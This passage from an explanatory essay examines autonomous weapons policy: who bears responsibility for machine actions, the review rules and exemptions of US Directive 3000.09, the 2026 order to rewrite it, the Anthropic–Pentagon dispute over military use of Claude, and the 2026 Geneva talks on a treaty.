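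In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed instead that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This ensures that someone can be held responsible, but it doesn't make blaming that person fair. A lieutenant who must either sign for the vehicles or leave the squad without them has little free choice. The arrangement seems more defensible for a general or minister who could have refused to field the weapon.

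It is probably fairest to hold whoever was at fault responsible. If the lieutenant gave permission to fire into a lane full of families, the lieutenant is responsible. If the permission was sound but an office had skipped the tests, its officials are responsible. Some deaths will occur even though everyone behaved reasonably, as happens with human soldiers too. In those cases the state can pay compensation and correct the software, but Sparrow is right that nobody deserves punishment.

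### What the American directive requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision of the policy, Directive 3000.09, as a Pentagon official, makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same correction before the revision, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy.

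*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's current policy, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The government has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Judgement can mean deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. This flexibility is sensible for a gun that has three seconds to hit a missile. It also means that, as weapons get faster, commanders could come to consider far less judgement appropriate without anyone breaking the rule.

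Allies use other phrases. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Australia did not join them and has not settled on a published standard. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard an ally has built into the targeting tool. A platoon that borrowed an ally's vehicles would have the same problem of inheriting the ally's standard.

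The directive's firmest control is a review by senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests against an enemy who interferes with it, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

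Several kinds of machine need no senior review, and the platoon might have some of each.

| Machine in the village | How the 2023 text treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition carrier that leaves on its own calculation | Not covered, because it is unarmed | No |
| Armed vehicle that attacks only a column the lieutenant has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking the other vehicles | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
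| Armed vehicle that picks out enemy soldiers once its link fails | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

An armed vehicle counts as semi-autonomous only if a person has chosen the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing only a type of tank is too general. The lieutenant could therefore assign the vehicle the column on the north road before the jamming began and leave it to attack that column, but could not tell it to attack any tanks that turned up.

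The defensive exemptions come closest to covering a force at a disadvantage. They apply to supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that outpace or outnumber the defenders. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. All of these weapons may target only equipment, so the exemptions do not cover their use against a company of 120 soldiers advancing on foot, even if the soldiers outnumber the defenders thirteen to one.

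A weapon is not exempt from the senior review just because it loses contact with its operator. Exempt weapons must let an operator step in, but the definition refers to how the weapon was designed, so a gun whose link is jammed might still qualify even when nobody could stop it. The 2023 version drops the 2012 rule on semi-autonomous weapons that lose their link, but the result is nearly the same, because a vehicle built to start choosing targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode. Any such mode for attacking people requires the senior review.

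The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". This could bring a weapon into service sooner when the odds are bad across a whole war, but it changes nothing for a unit facing bad odds in one village. The lieutenant's superiors must also make sure that units do not alter a weapon to operate outside its approval.

It is hard to know how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through them. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals until 2029 and notice of any waiver. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive binds only the Defense Department and leaves out the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years.

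### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

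The memorandum, which gives some idea of what the President wanted, tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which leaves no place for a machine. Despite its broader heading, the passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not cover who answers when a weapon kills the wrong person. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed that responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, not the software.

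People who know the directive well were fairly calm about the order. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz saw more continuity than change and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days was enough to make modest changes but not to do a sweeping overhaul properly. He said speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

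Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and local civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that the country would close its bases or airspace to them. For example, a decoy could draw fire towards a village, and the resulting loss of access could do the United States more damage than the strike itself.

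### What should count as a weapon

The rewrite also reopened the question of what the directive covers. Bondar and Mande at CSIS argue that targeting software should be treated as a weapon because the directive's definition depends on who selects and engages the target, not on what explodes. They would extend the definition to "any agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

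The platoon's coordinator is an unarmed sensor vehicle, so the directive does not apply to it, even though it could tell ten armed vehicles what to shoot. The directive's existing text partly addresses this by defining an operator as a person. An armed vehicle that takes its targets from the coordinator therefore has no operator choosing them and must count as autonomous. The proposal would add a review of the coordinating software itself. An update to that software changes the behaviour of all ten vehicles at once, and officials examining one vehicle at a time could miss the change.

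Bondar and Mande go too far when they add that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". Software that routes ammunition or forecasts the weather can also lead to a kill. If the senior officials had to review all of it, they would have less time to review the vehicle that picks out people.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours tightening the present definitions over replacing them. A smaller revision would fit Shanahan's view of what the Pentagon could do well in 90 days, and would disrupt fewer approvals and test plans. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since one added sentence could define software that assigns targets to weapons as part of the weapon system.

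Neither change would address a person approving the coordinator's list in two seconds. That person counts as the operator who selected the targets, so the vehicles remain semi-autonomous and do not need the senior review. A definition based on selecting and engaging targets would also not cover a decision to abandon the village.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum followed a dispute over whether a company may limit the military use of its AI model. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model the government authorised for classified networks. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Breaking Defense reports that the dispute began in February 2026, when the company questioned the reported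 use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cancelled its federal contracts.

Anthropic held that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. Since neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons, Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government had set for itself.

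Both sides have a reasonable case. Voters can't remove a software company as they can a government, and a lieutenant needs vehicles that the supplier can't switch off during an attack. But the supplier may know more than anyone else about how its model fails, and its warnings have legal weight. If a company tells the Pentagon that a model is unfit to choose targets and officials use it for that anyway, they will find it hard to claim later that they could not have known.

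Refusing to sell a model for some purpose is different from keeping the power to disable it after the sale, and the memorandum restricts both. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. Whatever one thinks of the rest, the ban on unapproved changes helps the lieutenant, because a silent update could alter when a vehicle fires or retreats.

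Anthropic challenged the government in two lawsuits. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for an emergency stay. Both orders were interim and left the main questions open. In June the lawsuits were continuing, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos despite the ban. It is unclear whether the courts have since made a final decision or the two sides have settled.

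### The Geneva conference

Many governments want international rules that would not depend on one country's directive or one company's contract. They have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

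According to JURIST, a legal news service, the members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. The members put off deciding whether it will be binding. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down because of opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

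The two countries gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, which is a weaker position. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward".

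Russia is right that the existing duties apply, as the lieutenant's order shows. But those duties don't settle how long a permission may last, how reliable a vehicle must be before anyone uses it near civilians, or who is responsible when the link fails. A treaty could set common rules on these questions, and an outnumbered force would have some reason to welcome them, because it gains little from dropping human approval if its enemy does the same. However, a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and neither side could easily check the software in the other's vehicles.

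Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The American exemptions make a similar distinction, allowing supervised weapons to stop drones and missiles without senior review but not exempting weapons that select soldiers as targets. Such a ban would let the platoon keep its protection against air attack, but would forbid the vehicles from choosing targets among the 120 soldiers coming up the road, which is the use an outnumbered platoon would most want.
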